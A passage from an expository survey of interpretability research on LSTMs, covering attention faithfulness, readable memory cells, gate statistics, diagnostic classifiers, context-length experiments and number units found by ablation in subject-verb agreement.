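| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
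| Quora pairs | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 78.74 | 78.40 | 78.61 | 77.78 |
| bAbI, two facts needed | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

Mohankumar and colleagues call the modified networks' accuracy comparable to the ordinary LSTM's, which is fair for most tasks but not for the CNN questions. On SST, both modified networks do no better than the network that reads each word separately, and on IMDb they do only slightly better. On these two datasets, keeping the states apart seems to have removed most of what the LSTM gained from context, while on Yelp it removed almost none.

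When Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights, the outputs of both modified networks changed substantially, while those of the ordinary LSTM changed little on several datasets. They also repeated Serrano and Smith's test, which removes states in order of attention until the decision changes. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM changed its decision only after losing a large fraction of its states, while the modified networks changed theirs much sooner. In paraphrase detection, the modified networks still needed many removals, which the researchers attributed to the need to read the whole sentence. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its answer after few removals, because its attention fell on the answer words.

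These results support the proposed explanation for why shuffling is often harmless, since the networks with less similar states were more sensitive to their weights. They are weaker evidence that the weights show which words the network uses, because shuffling is likely to matter once the states differ, whatever the states contain. A network that stored each word's content in the next word's state could have very diverse states and do well in both tests, but its heatmap would be wrong at every position.

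On the whole, high attention weights seem to fall on words that matter to the prediction more often in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to pick a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. On SST, these words received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62% in the Diversity LSTM, even though the Diversity LSTM's set was smaller. On Amazon reviews, their share of the attention rose only from 35% to 40% while their share of the text grew from 16% to 24%, so they received less attention relative to their number. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on 13 of the 14 tasks, for example from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

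Fifteen computer science graduates also compared heatmaps from the two networks for 200 examples per dataset. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap as an explanation of the prediction in 72.3% of cases for Yelp, 62.2% for SNLI, 88.4% for the Quora pairs and 99.0% for the simplest bAbI task. The heatmaps differed visibly on punctuation, which received 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's attention on Yelp and 28.6% of the other network's. The graduates could judge only whether a heatmap looked reasonable, so their preference is evidence of plausibility.

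### Tying each state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder aimed at the link to words directly. They suspected that attention fails as an explanation because a classifier's training rewards only the right label. Nothing in it requires the state at a word to retain information about that word. They therefore added a word-level objective to the training of bidirectional LSTMs and tried two versions. "Tying" penalises the squared distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of its own word, averaged over the $T$ words of the text:

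$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other version hides 15% of the words at random and trains the network both to classify the text and to predict each hidden word from the state at its position.

The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, and the number of points lost when the trained attention weights were shuffled. All the networks use additive attention.

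| Dataset | Ordinary, F1 | Ordinary, loss | Tying, F1 | Tying, loss | Hidden words, F1 | Hidden words, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

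Both objectives made the classifiers more dependent on their attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 2.7 points. The states also retained more information about their words. On SST, an estimate of the information shared between a state and its word vector rose from 2.3 to 4.9 with tying and to 3.7 with hidden words.

But retaining the word is apparently not enough. Tutek and Šnajder also tried attaching the word vector to each hidden state, which guarantees that the information is there, but this hardly changed the loss from shuffling on four of the five datasets. Adding the vector to the state instead gave similar results. On SST, it raised the shared information to 5.1, above the figure for tying, but the average probability per state fell only from 0.712 to 0.685, compared with 0.586 for tying. This is probably because a state can hold both its own word and the answer for the whole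 text. Tying leaves less room for the answer in the states of neutral words.

Tutek and Šnajder's definition of faithful attention is questionable. They call attention faithful if it falls on the words a human reader would judge relevant to the decision, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. If a classifier relied on a film's title to predict its rating, its attention would count as unfaithful even if the heatmap correctly highlighted the title. The shuffling results don't depend on this definition. Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods are "by no means" foolproof and that answering the question requires datasets in which people have marked the relevant words.

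### The repaired model and the original

Training an LSTM with a penalty on similar states produces a new model, the Diversity LSTM. Its attention may be a good guide to its own predictions, but this does not make the original LSTM's heatmaps more faithful. On Yelp the two networks are almost equally accurate, yet one gives nine times as much of its attention to punctuation as the other. If a hospital already uses an ordinary LSTM, a heatmap from a Diversity LSTM describes a different model from the one that made the hospital's predictions, even where both give the same label. For the same reason, the different heatmaps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained classifiers could not prove that the original heatmaps were unfaithful.

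Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, provide evidence that such training changes more than the attention weights. They trained bidirectional LSTMs with the conicity penalty or with tying, then compared word importance scores from methods such as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. On SST, the average correlation between methods (Pearson's r) was 0.65 for the ordinary network, 0.90 with the conicity penalty and 0.86 with tying. On IMDb, tying raised it from 0.72 to 0.80, but the conicity penalty lowered it to 0.64, although the word rankings agreed slightly better (tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52). They suspect that overly similar states make both attention and the other methods unreliable. If so, switching from attention to a saliency method would not fully solve the problem for an ordinary LSTM.

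Someone who needs readable heatmaps can still use the retrained model instead of the original. They would have to accept its accuracy, which was almost five points lower for the Diversity LSTM on CNN questions, and test its attention on their own task.

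## Memory cells and gate statistics in character-level LSTMs

Attention weights multiply hidden states, so interpreting the weights depends on knowing what the states contain. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues examined the memory directly in networks without an attention layer. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with one to three layers, to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters, almost all plain prose) or the Linux kernel source code (6.2 million characters, full of brackets and indentation). The networks read one character at a time, including spaces and line breaks, so 100 steps cover only about 20 words.

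### Cells that follow quotations and line length

Karpathy and colleagues found an LSTM cell whose value starts high after each line break and slowly falls until the next one. Other cells switch on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and the value of another rises with indentation depth. One quote cell stayed on for about 230 characters. This is surprising because training unrolled the network for only 100 characters, so the error signal could travel back at most 100 steps and could not reach the opening mark from the end of that quotation. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then also worked on longer ones.

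There are at least two ways for a cell to stay on for that long. The forget gate can remain very close to 1. At a constant 0.999, 79% of the original value is left after 230 characters, but at 0.99 only 10% is left and at 0.9 practically nothing. Alternatively, the network can keep rewriting the value. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 and the network adds 0.1 at every character inside the quotation:

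$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.1$$

A cell that starts at 1 can stay at 1 indefinitely, even though hardly any of its original content is left after 50 characters. An LSTM can renew the value because it reaches the next step's gates and candidate through the hidden state. In the plot, this cell would have the same colour as one that kept its original content.

Forgetting can be useful in itself, so a forget gate below 1 need not mean that the network is discarding something irrelevant. For example, if the line-length cell starts at 1 and its forget gate stays at 0.98, its value falls to 0.24 after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in this copy of *War and Peace*. The network could use this value to track its position in the line. Whether the cell works this way is unknown, since it might also subtract a small amount at each step.

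### Saturation plots

To look beyond single cells, Karpathy and colleagues plotted each gate by the fraction of time steps it spent above 0.9 (horizontal axis) and below 0.1 (vertical axis). A gate that is always almost fully open appears at the bottom right, one that is always almost shut appears at the top left, and one that always stays between the thresholds appears at the origin.

Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was fully open or shut. Several forget gates were almost always open, and they called the cells with these gates "nearly perfect integrators". No forget gate was almost always shut, so no cell cleared its memory at every step. No output gate was consistently open or shut. Most gates in the first layer were rarely fully open or shut, and the researchers could not explain why.

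A cell whose forget gate is plotted at the bottom right may still lack long memory. If the gate stayed just above 0.9, or was usually at 1 but occasionally dropped to 0, the cell would lose the start of a 230-character quotation. Conversely, the rewriting cell could hold a value for as long as the network kept refreshing it, even though its forget gate, at 0.89, would never pass the 0.9 threshold.

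The GRU plot has a similar weakness. In the first layer, the update and reset gates were both rarely above 0.9. An update gate above 0.9 would keep nearly all of the old state. (Karpathy and colleagues define the update gate the other way round, so in their plot it is rarely below 0.1.) They read this as a sign that the layer barely uses its previous state. But an update gate at 0.5 is also below 0.9, and it gives the old state half the weight at every step. Such a layer would still use its previous state, though its memory would be short, with about 3% left after five steps.

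Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured the memory of individual units without using gate values. They fed an LSTM the same passage twice, once after its original context and once after a random one, and recorded how long each unit's activation differed between the two runs. A unit's timescale is the number of steps until the difference has fallen by half. In the top layer of a character-level LSTM trained on Wikipedia, over 63% of the units had timescales below 3 characters, fewer than 15% had timescales above 10, and the longest timescale was about 50 characters. The measure includes information that a unit keeps by rewriting it, because it counts any lasting difference, however the unit preserves it.

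These results come from a different network, so they don't contradict the 230-character quote cell, but they suggest that few cells have long memories. A half-life is an average over many contexts, so it may not reveal a cell's long memory for one rare kind of event. Chien and colleagues found that most units in a word-level LSTM lost nearly all trace of the earlier context when that context ended in a full stop. A unit can therefore have a long memory within a sentence and almost none across sentences, which a single figure per gate cannot show.

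### Evidence from the predictions

In the same paper, Karpathy and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting any cell. They compared the networks with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character using only statistics about the 20 characters before it. They measured the average cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct character. The best recurrent network scored 1.077 on *War and Peace*, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model. For the Linux code, they compare 0.84 with 0.889. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the recurrent networks typically gave the correct character a probability of 34% on the novel and 43% on the code, against 30% and 41% for the 20-gram model.

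The 1.077 belongs to a three-layer GRU, which has no separate memory cells at all. The best LSTM was almost as good, at 1.082.

Karpathy and colleagues call these losses weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back, which seems right. On *War and Peace*, the statistical model did no better using 20 characters (a loss of 1.195) than using 7 (1.194), probably because long strings of characters rarely recur exactly. A network could beat it just by making better use of the last 20 characters, for instance by treating similar words alike.

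Comparing the models on individual characters is more informative. On the Linux code, the ten characters on which the LSTM gained most over the 20-gram model were mainly structural, including opening and closing braces, closing round and square brackets, the semicolon, the tab and the space. The 20-gram model did best on capital letters and digits. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM gained most on the line break, followed by the space and the quotation mark. Lines are about 70 characters long, so the start of the current line is usually outside the 20-gram model's range, and the LSTM must have carried some information about it from further back. The other characters on the LSTM's list for the novel are less informative, because they include some, such as "7", "d" and "k", that have no obvious connection with distant text.

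Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the Linux code by their distance from the matching opening brace and averaged the probability that each model gave to the correct character. The LSTM was only slightly better at distances up to 20 characters. Its advantage grew up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. This is good evidence of memory beyond 20 characters. It also shows that the memory becomes less useful with distance, which we wouldn't expect from the picture of the 230-character quote cell. The test doesn't establish that the LSTM remembers the opening brace itself, because it might instead follow the indentation, which also indicates when a block of code is about to end.

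Their analysis of errors shows that much of the networks' skill came from using nearby characters. They counted an error whenever a network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. Going from a small LSTM to one with 26 times as many parameters removed about 44,000 errors, and a model using no more than nine characters could have avoided 81% of these. The LSTM also made poor use of repeated words. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always failed in the same way on the second, although the name had occurred only a few characters earlier.

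### How many cells are readable, and does the output depend on them?

Karpathy and colleagues showed a handful of cells and did not report how many they had examined. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) give a rough count for a similar network in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*. Their LSTM had one layer of 256 units and was trained on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. For each unit they listed the five inputs that activated it most strongly, and a person could recognise a pattern in these inputs for about 40 units (16%). This count probably overstates how many units have a clear function, because five extreme examples may share a feature that has little to do with the unit's behaviour on ordinary text.

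One of the 40 units shows how a convincing picture can suggest the wrong function. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez concluded that the unit more likely marks the end of a familiar string of letters, whether or not the word continues, than signals that a space comes next. Its activation often peaks at the last letter of a word, but it also peaks after "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". Over the whole training text, its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability the network gave to a following space.

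The LSTM predicts quotation marks better than the 20-gram model, and one of its cells follows quotations, but neither finding shows that the network uses this cell to predict the closing quotation mark. Other cells may carry the same information. Karpathy and colleagues did not switch the cell off, as *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) later did with units of a word-level LSTM. Even then, a small effect would not prove that the information is unimportant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing one readable unit from a non-recurrent part of a language model changed almost nothing, because many other units carried the same feature. Removing the feature from all of them at once did considerable damage.

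Chien and colleagues switched off small groups of units in their word-level LSTM. Removing ten units with long timescales reduced accuracy only for the last words of sentences, where the most context has built up. This links long memory to the output more directly than a plot does, although they describe the analysis as preliminary.

### Checking one pattern against a whole corpus

A more systematic search can reduce the risk of choosing flattering examples. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool for such searches. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the cells whose values stay above the threshold throughout. The user can also require that the cells be below the threshold just before or after the stretch. The tool then searches the dataset for other stretches where as many of these cells as possible are above the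 threshold, and lists the 50 best matches with annotations such as parts of speech.

In an LSTM trained on newspaper text, marking "a very marked improvement" produced a list of only noun phrases, and marking "has invited" produced verb phrases. The first list is evidence against the hypothesis that these cells respond to the word "improvement".

However, the search ranks passages by how many of the chosen cells are on, so noun phrases that leave those cells off never appear. The results can show that the pattern usually means a noun phrase, but not that most noun phrases produce it. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis and is meant to supply clues. To follow this one up outside the tool, they recorded which cells were on in each annotated noun and verb phrase in part of the corpus and plotted the patterns in two dimensions. The two kinds of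 phrase formed largely separate groups.

They also report that single cells with a clear meaning were rare in networks trained on text, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. These are much the same cells that Karpathy and colleagues had shown. Single cells were much easier to interpret in a network trained on the chords of pop songs, where one cell could stay on throughout a standard progression.

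### Diagnostic classifiers on nested arithmetic

If most information is spread over many cells, plotting them one by one will not show it. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, ran into this problem with a GRU of only 15 units. The network processed arithmetic expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time and had to output the result, here 2.

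They considered two ways of doing this. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results until it needs them. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, which requires keeping track of the signs in front of the open brackets. For 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the two strategies predict different stored values:

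| Number just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues first tried the methods of Karpathy and colleagues. In the activation plots, two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would switch between adding and subtracting. Judging by the output layer's weights, one of them lowered the predicted result while the other had hardly any direct influence on it, so units that look alike in a plot can affect the output differently. The saturation plot showed that some units kept their old values much of the time, and that a few did so more often in longer expressions. None of these analyses showed which strategy the network followed.

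They therefore trained what they call diagnostic classifiers. For each hypothesis, they calculated the value $v_t$ that the network ought to be storing at step $t$, then trained a simple linear function to recover it from the hidden state:

$$\hat{v}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

The GRU stays unchanged. If the predictions $\hat{v}_t$ match $v_t$ on new expressions, the hidden state contains the value in an easily readable form. Across 5,000 nine-number expressions, the correlation was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive values. A classifier also predicted, with 93% accuracy at this length, whether the next number should be added or subtracted.

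The match was imperfect. The classifier and the GRU both did badly on exactly the expressions that should be easy under the cumulative strategy, those whose brackets all close at the end, so that the network never has to return to an earlier sign. The totals recovered by the classifier also changed smoothly where the true totals jump. The network seems to do something similar to the cumulative strategy but more gradual.

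A successful classifier shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. A hidden state could retain a running total as a by-product while the output depended on something else. Here the network is fairly likely to use the total, because the final total is the answer and the output layer is a linear function of the last hidden state. A direct test would shift the hidden state along $w$ in the middle of an expression and check whether the final answer changed accordingly, but Hupkes and colleagues did not run one. If a classifier fails, the network may still store the value in a form that a linear function cannot recover.

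A more flexible classifier would find more features, but it might do the calculation itself. If the state only preserved the numbers and signs, the classifier could add them up and appear to have found a total in the state. Hupkes and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk for gates. A gate affects the output only after a multiplication and a non-linear function, so a linear classifier may be too simple to interpret it, while a more complex one may find features that the network never uses.

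### How far back the context matters

Researchers can test what information a network uses by changing the text and measuring its predictions, without knowing where it stores that information. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this with a word-level LSTM trained on newspaper articles (the Penn Treebank) or on Wikipedia (WikiText-2). They compared the trained network's predictions from only the most recent $n$ words with its predictions from the full preceding text. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-text value at about 150 words for the newspaper articles and 250 for Wikipedia.

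The LSTM uses distant text, but much less precisely than nearby text. Shuffling the words within a 20-word window made little difference unless the window covered the 20 most recent words. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect on performance, but replacing those words with random ones made the predictions worse. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the network retains rough information about the topic from that far back, but not the order of the words.

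Another comparison supports this, suggesting that the network copies recent words but guesses distant ones from the general topic. For words that had last appeared more than 50 words earlier, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. For words that had also appeared nearby, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 9%, compared with 3.5% for deleting the distant text.

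The amount of context the network needed also depended on the word it was predicting. It needed only the last 10 words to predict articles and other determiners, about 50 for frequent words, and more than 200 for rare words. A single figure for the network's memory hides these differences, much as an average gate value does.

The experiments also bear on the claim that LSTMs discard irrelevant words. Removing function words such as "the" and "of" from more than about 20 words back hardly affected the network's predictions, whereas removing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did affect them. The network therefore predicts as though it had dropped the distant function words. The gates may keep these words out of the memory, the words may fade from it, or the output layer may ignore what remains of them. The predictions alone don't show which explanation is correct.

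Khandelwal and colleagues treat their losses as upper bounds, because their network was not trained on shortened or shuffled text. They cite an LSTM by Chelba and colleagues that was trained with only 13 words of context and had a perplexity about 8% higher than with unlimited context. Limiting their own network to 13 words after training raised its perplexity by 25%. They attribute the difference to how the two networks were trained, so some of their LSTM's dependence on distant words may come from training on full-length text rather than from the task.

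## Gate traces and unit ablation in subject-verb agreement

An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number (singular or plural), as in "the boys near the car greet" and "the boy near the cars greets". A network that reads from left to right must remember the subject's number until it reaches the verb, and not replace it with the number of the noun in between. Agreement is a good test of gate traces because we know what the network has to store and when it needs it.

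*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), studies a network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The network has two layers of 650 units each. Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted the network as right if, just before the verb, it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

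### Removing each of the 1,300 units

They held each unit's activation at zero, one unit at a time, and repeated the tests. Two units in the second layer had the largest effects. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a dash where removing the unit reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
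| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy greets, the boys greet | 100 | – | – |

Removing unit 776 did this much damage only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. If removing either unit had made the network worse at everything, it should have hurt performance on both kinds of sentence.

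On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect. The researchers would probably have overlooked the singular unit if they had not also tested sentences built from templates.

### The predicted gates and the measured ones

From the LSTM equations, Lakretz and colleagues worked out what the gates of a number unit would have to do. For the singular unit and the sentence "the boy near the cars greets", the ideal values are as follows:

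| Word just read | Input gate | Forget gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 1 | 0 | no prediction |
| near | 0 | 1 | no prediction |
| the | 0 | 1 | no prediction |
| cars | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At "boy", the unit clears its old content and writes the new number. It keeps that number while the closed input gate blocks "cars", then releases the number just before the verb. With a plural subject, the singular unit's input gate should stay closed throughout.

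The measured traces of both units followed this sequence, with the plural unit responding to plural subjects, except that the input gate closed late. It had fallen by the word after the subject but was still above zero. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that compound nouns explain the delay. In "the car keys", the second noun carries the subject's number, so if the gate closed immediately after "car", the unit would keep the wrong number. When the subject is a single noun, the next word is never an interfering noun, so closing late does no harm. One could test this explanation by checking whether the gate opens again at "keys".

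The forget gate is less informative here than it looks, because the memory has to last only three words and a gate held at 0.9 would still keep 73% of it. The closed input gate may matter more, because if it were open, "cars" could overwrite or cancel the stored grammatical number.

### Why the prediction adds to the trace

The predicted sequence could have been wrong at several points, for instance if the input gate had opened again at "cars". It is much easier to think of a function that fits a trace after seeing it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that finding a unit with an interesting property is weak evidence, and that a stronger hypothesis predicts how changing the unit will affect the network's behaviour.

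The paper presents the prediction before the traces, but the researchers may not have worked in that order. The prediction includes a unit that responds only to singular subjects, which the task doesn't require, because a single unit could store both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. That part of the prediction probably came from the ablation results.

The ablation shows that the network depends on the two units. Leavitt and Morcos mention a contrasting case from another LSTM, whose well-known "sentiment neuron" tracks whether a text is positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed that neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

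The output weights show how the stored number reaches the verb. Both units store their number as a negative value, so the singular unit favours singular verbs only if its weights to them are negative, which makes the product positive. Lakretz and colleagues found that each unit's weights to singular and plural verbs formed separate groups with the expected signs. The weights of two arbitrarily chosen comparison units showed no such separation.

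Together, the ablation, the gate traces and the output weights are good evidence that the two units carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb. The ablation alone would not rule out that the units are necessary for some reason unrelated to number.

### Short-range units and the syntax unit

Removing either number unit did little harm in short sentences such as "the boys greet", so the network must also hold the number elsewhere. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, excluding the two number units, and then applied it at later words. They used only sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The classifier worked well until the second noun, where its area under the curve fell to about 0 (guessing would give 0.5). It was consistently wrong there because the activity had switched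 to the second noun's number.

They found ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

A plot of only the two number units could mislead because it leaves out the short-range units. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the number units almost always held the right number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the short-range units interfered. Someone who looked only at the two traces would usually see the correct number stored and could not tell why the verb was wrong.

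The traces also don't show what opens and closes the gates. The researchers suspected that other units tracked sentence structure, so they trained a regression model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases were still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". The model explained 85% of the variation on new sentences and relied heavily on a small group of units.

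One of these, unit 1150, becomes more active between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the two number units' forget gates are strongly positive (8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight), and its weights to their input gates are strongly negative (16 and 7 below). While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which is what storing the number requires.

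This is a plausible account of how the network controls its memory, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the number units. Removing the whole group of syntax units lowered accuracy on sentences with an interfering noun, and the drop was significant in most conditions. Unit 1150 was among the 1,300 units removed one at a time, but removing it did not have an effect comparable to removing 776 or 988. If it alone controlled their gates, removing it should have been just as damaging, so other units probably help to control them.

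### Italian models and nested sentences

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on an Italian LSTM of the same size and on 19 more they trained from different random starting points. In 19 of the 20 models, the unit whose removal did the most damage had the familiar gate pattern: its input gate opened at the subject and then closed, and its forget gate stayed high until the verb. In seven of these models the unit stored both numbers, with opposite signs, whereas the English network had a separate unit for each. They also found units that carried grammatical gender to a later adjective in much the same way. They did not look for syntax units in Italian because they lacked the resources.

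Removing one unit did less damage in Italian than in English. In the main Italian model, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb. No single removal brought any of the 20 models down to chance. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone had done, then removed the top two together, the top three, and so on up to ten. Removing two units brought average accuracy down to about chance. Removing more took it to around 10%, which means the damaged models nearly always chose the singular verb.

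So the Italian models seem to default to singular and use their number units mainly for plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Pythia-70M, a small Transformer. Removing "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, while the corresponding singular features had less effect.

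Because so few units carry number, Lakretz and colleagues expected the network to have trouble with sentences that require it to store two numbers at once. An example, translated from Italian, is "the sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid". The network has to store the number of "sons" until it reaches "avoid" and, in the meantime, the number of "girl" until it reaches "loves".

The prediction was right. When the two subjects differed in number, the network usually still chose the correct form of the outer verb but did worse than chance on the inner verb, mostly giving "loves" the number of "sons". Without the phrase "next to the fathers", it still made many errors on the inner verb but did better than chance, presumably because the short-range units could help. It made almost no errors when the first verb came before the second subject, as in "the son says that the girl next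 to the fathers loves".

Sixty-one Italian speakers also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones. Unlike the network, they stayed above chance on the hardest sentences, but only slightly.

The trace of the Italian number unit stays steady in these nested sentences. The unit holds the number of "sons" from the subject to the outer verb, across the inner clause. This same memory supplies the wrong number for the inner verb, but the steady trace might lead a reader to conclude that the network handles such sentences well. Lakretz and colleagues could predict the failure because they knew how few units stored number.

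### Limits of removing single units

If two units carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example from a network that classifies handwritten digits. For one digit, removing a particular pair of units caused errors on more than half of the images, all of which the network had classified correctly with only one of the two removed. An LSTM with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs, so testing them all is laborious. The ranking used for the Italian models doesn't solve this problem, because two units that can fully replace each other would both rank near the bottom.

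Other parts of a network may also seem to compensate for a loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these parts often counteract the removed one even before its removal. Suppose one unit adds 10 points to the score of the right verb, and another responds to it by subtracting 3. Removing the first unit also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7 and the unit looks less important than it is. In four Transformers, 52 of the 81 neurons and other components they tested behaved like the second unit.

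The English LSTM has a related arrangement that could have the opposite effect. Its two number units inhibit each other. When one is active, it pushes the other's input and forget gates towards 0. Without unit 776, the singular unit may therefore be freer to store the number of "Pat" in "the boys near Pat greet". That might be why accuracy on this type of sentence fell to 39.9%, well below chance. But the short-range units also follow the latest noun, so they could be responsible instead.

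Another difficulty is the choice of zero as the replacement value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that the rest of the network usually did not encounter this value in training, and prefers to substitute activations from other real inputs. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between deleting information and inserting misleading information. For each component of GPT-2 small, an early Transformer, they looked for the constant replacement that did the least harm on one task. For the median component, this constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero. But in the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zero did less damage than the average activation.

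Zero is probably an ordinary value for the number units, but one that can signal the wrong number. The singular unit's input gate stays closed after a plural subject, so its activation should then be close to zero. Setting the unit to zero in "the boy near the cars" therefore gives it about the value it would have after "the boys", and some of the damage to agreement may come from this false signal. This makes it harder to tell how much information the unit held, but the verb prediction still clearly depends on the unit's value.

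We also don't know whether the two units are used only for agreement, because the tests covered nothing else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that removing the attention heads and larger blocks that five Transformers relied on for one task harmed other tasks about as much. Individual neurons were more specific to their task, so the problem may be smaller for single LSTM units.

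Researchers can avoid some of these problems by swapping activations between two sentences that differ only in the subject's number. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this with 18 neurons and one attention head of the Transformer Pythia-1B. They ran "the key to the cabinet" with the values that these components had taken for "the keys to the cabinet". This moved the model's preference between "is" and "are" 83% of the way from its value for the singular sentence to its value for the plural one. The equivalent test for the LSTM would be to give unit 988 the value it takes for "boys" while the network reads "boy".

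### Correcting the stored number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already altered the states of the same English LSTM, though without singling out individual units. They trained diagnostic classifiers to predict the verb's number. In the second layer, a classifier using the cell state was right 91% of the time for sentences where the LSTM later chose the correct verb, and 65% of the time for sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong one. Classifiers using the gates were right 86–87% and 60–61% of the time, so gate values also contain information about number.

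In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers already did worse at the subject, before any interfering noun. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the LSTM just after the subject and let the classifiers predict the number of the verb. They then moved the hidden and cell states a small step in the direction that reduced the classifier's error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - 0.5\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} \qquad\qquad c_t \leftarrow c_t - 0.5\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_t}$$

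The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Its predictions of the other words hardly changed. The effect on the states lasted through the following words and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

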